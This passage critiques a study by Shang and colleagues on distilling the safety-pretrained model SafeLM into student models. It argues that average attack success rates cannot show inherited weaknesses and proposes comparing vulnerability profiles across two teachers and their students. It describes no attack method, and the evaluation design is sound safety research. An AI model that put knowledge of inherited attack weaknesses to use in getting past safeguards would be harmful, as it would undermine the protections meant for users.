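Shang and colleagues report only average attack success rates, so their results can't show whether the students inherited SafeLM's particular weaknesses. Testing this would require vulnerability profiles for SafeLM, a second safety-pretrained teacher, and each teacher's students before and after distillation. If a student's profile moved closer to its own teacher's than to the other teacher's, it would have inherited some of its teacher's weaknesses.
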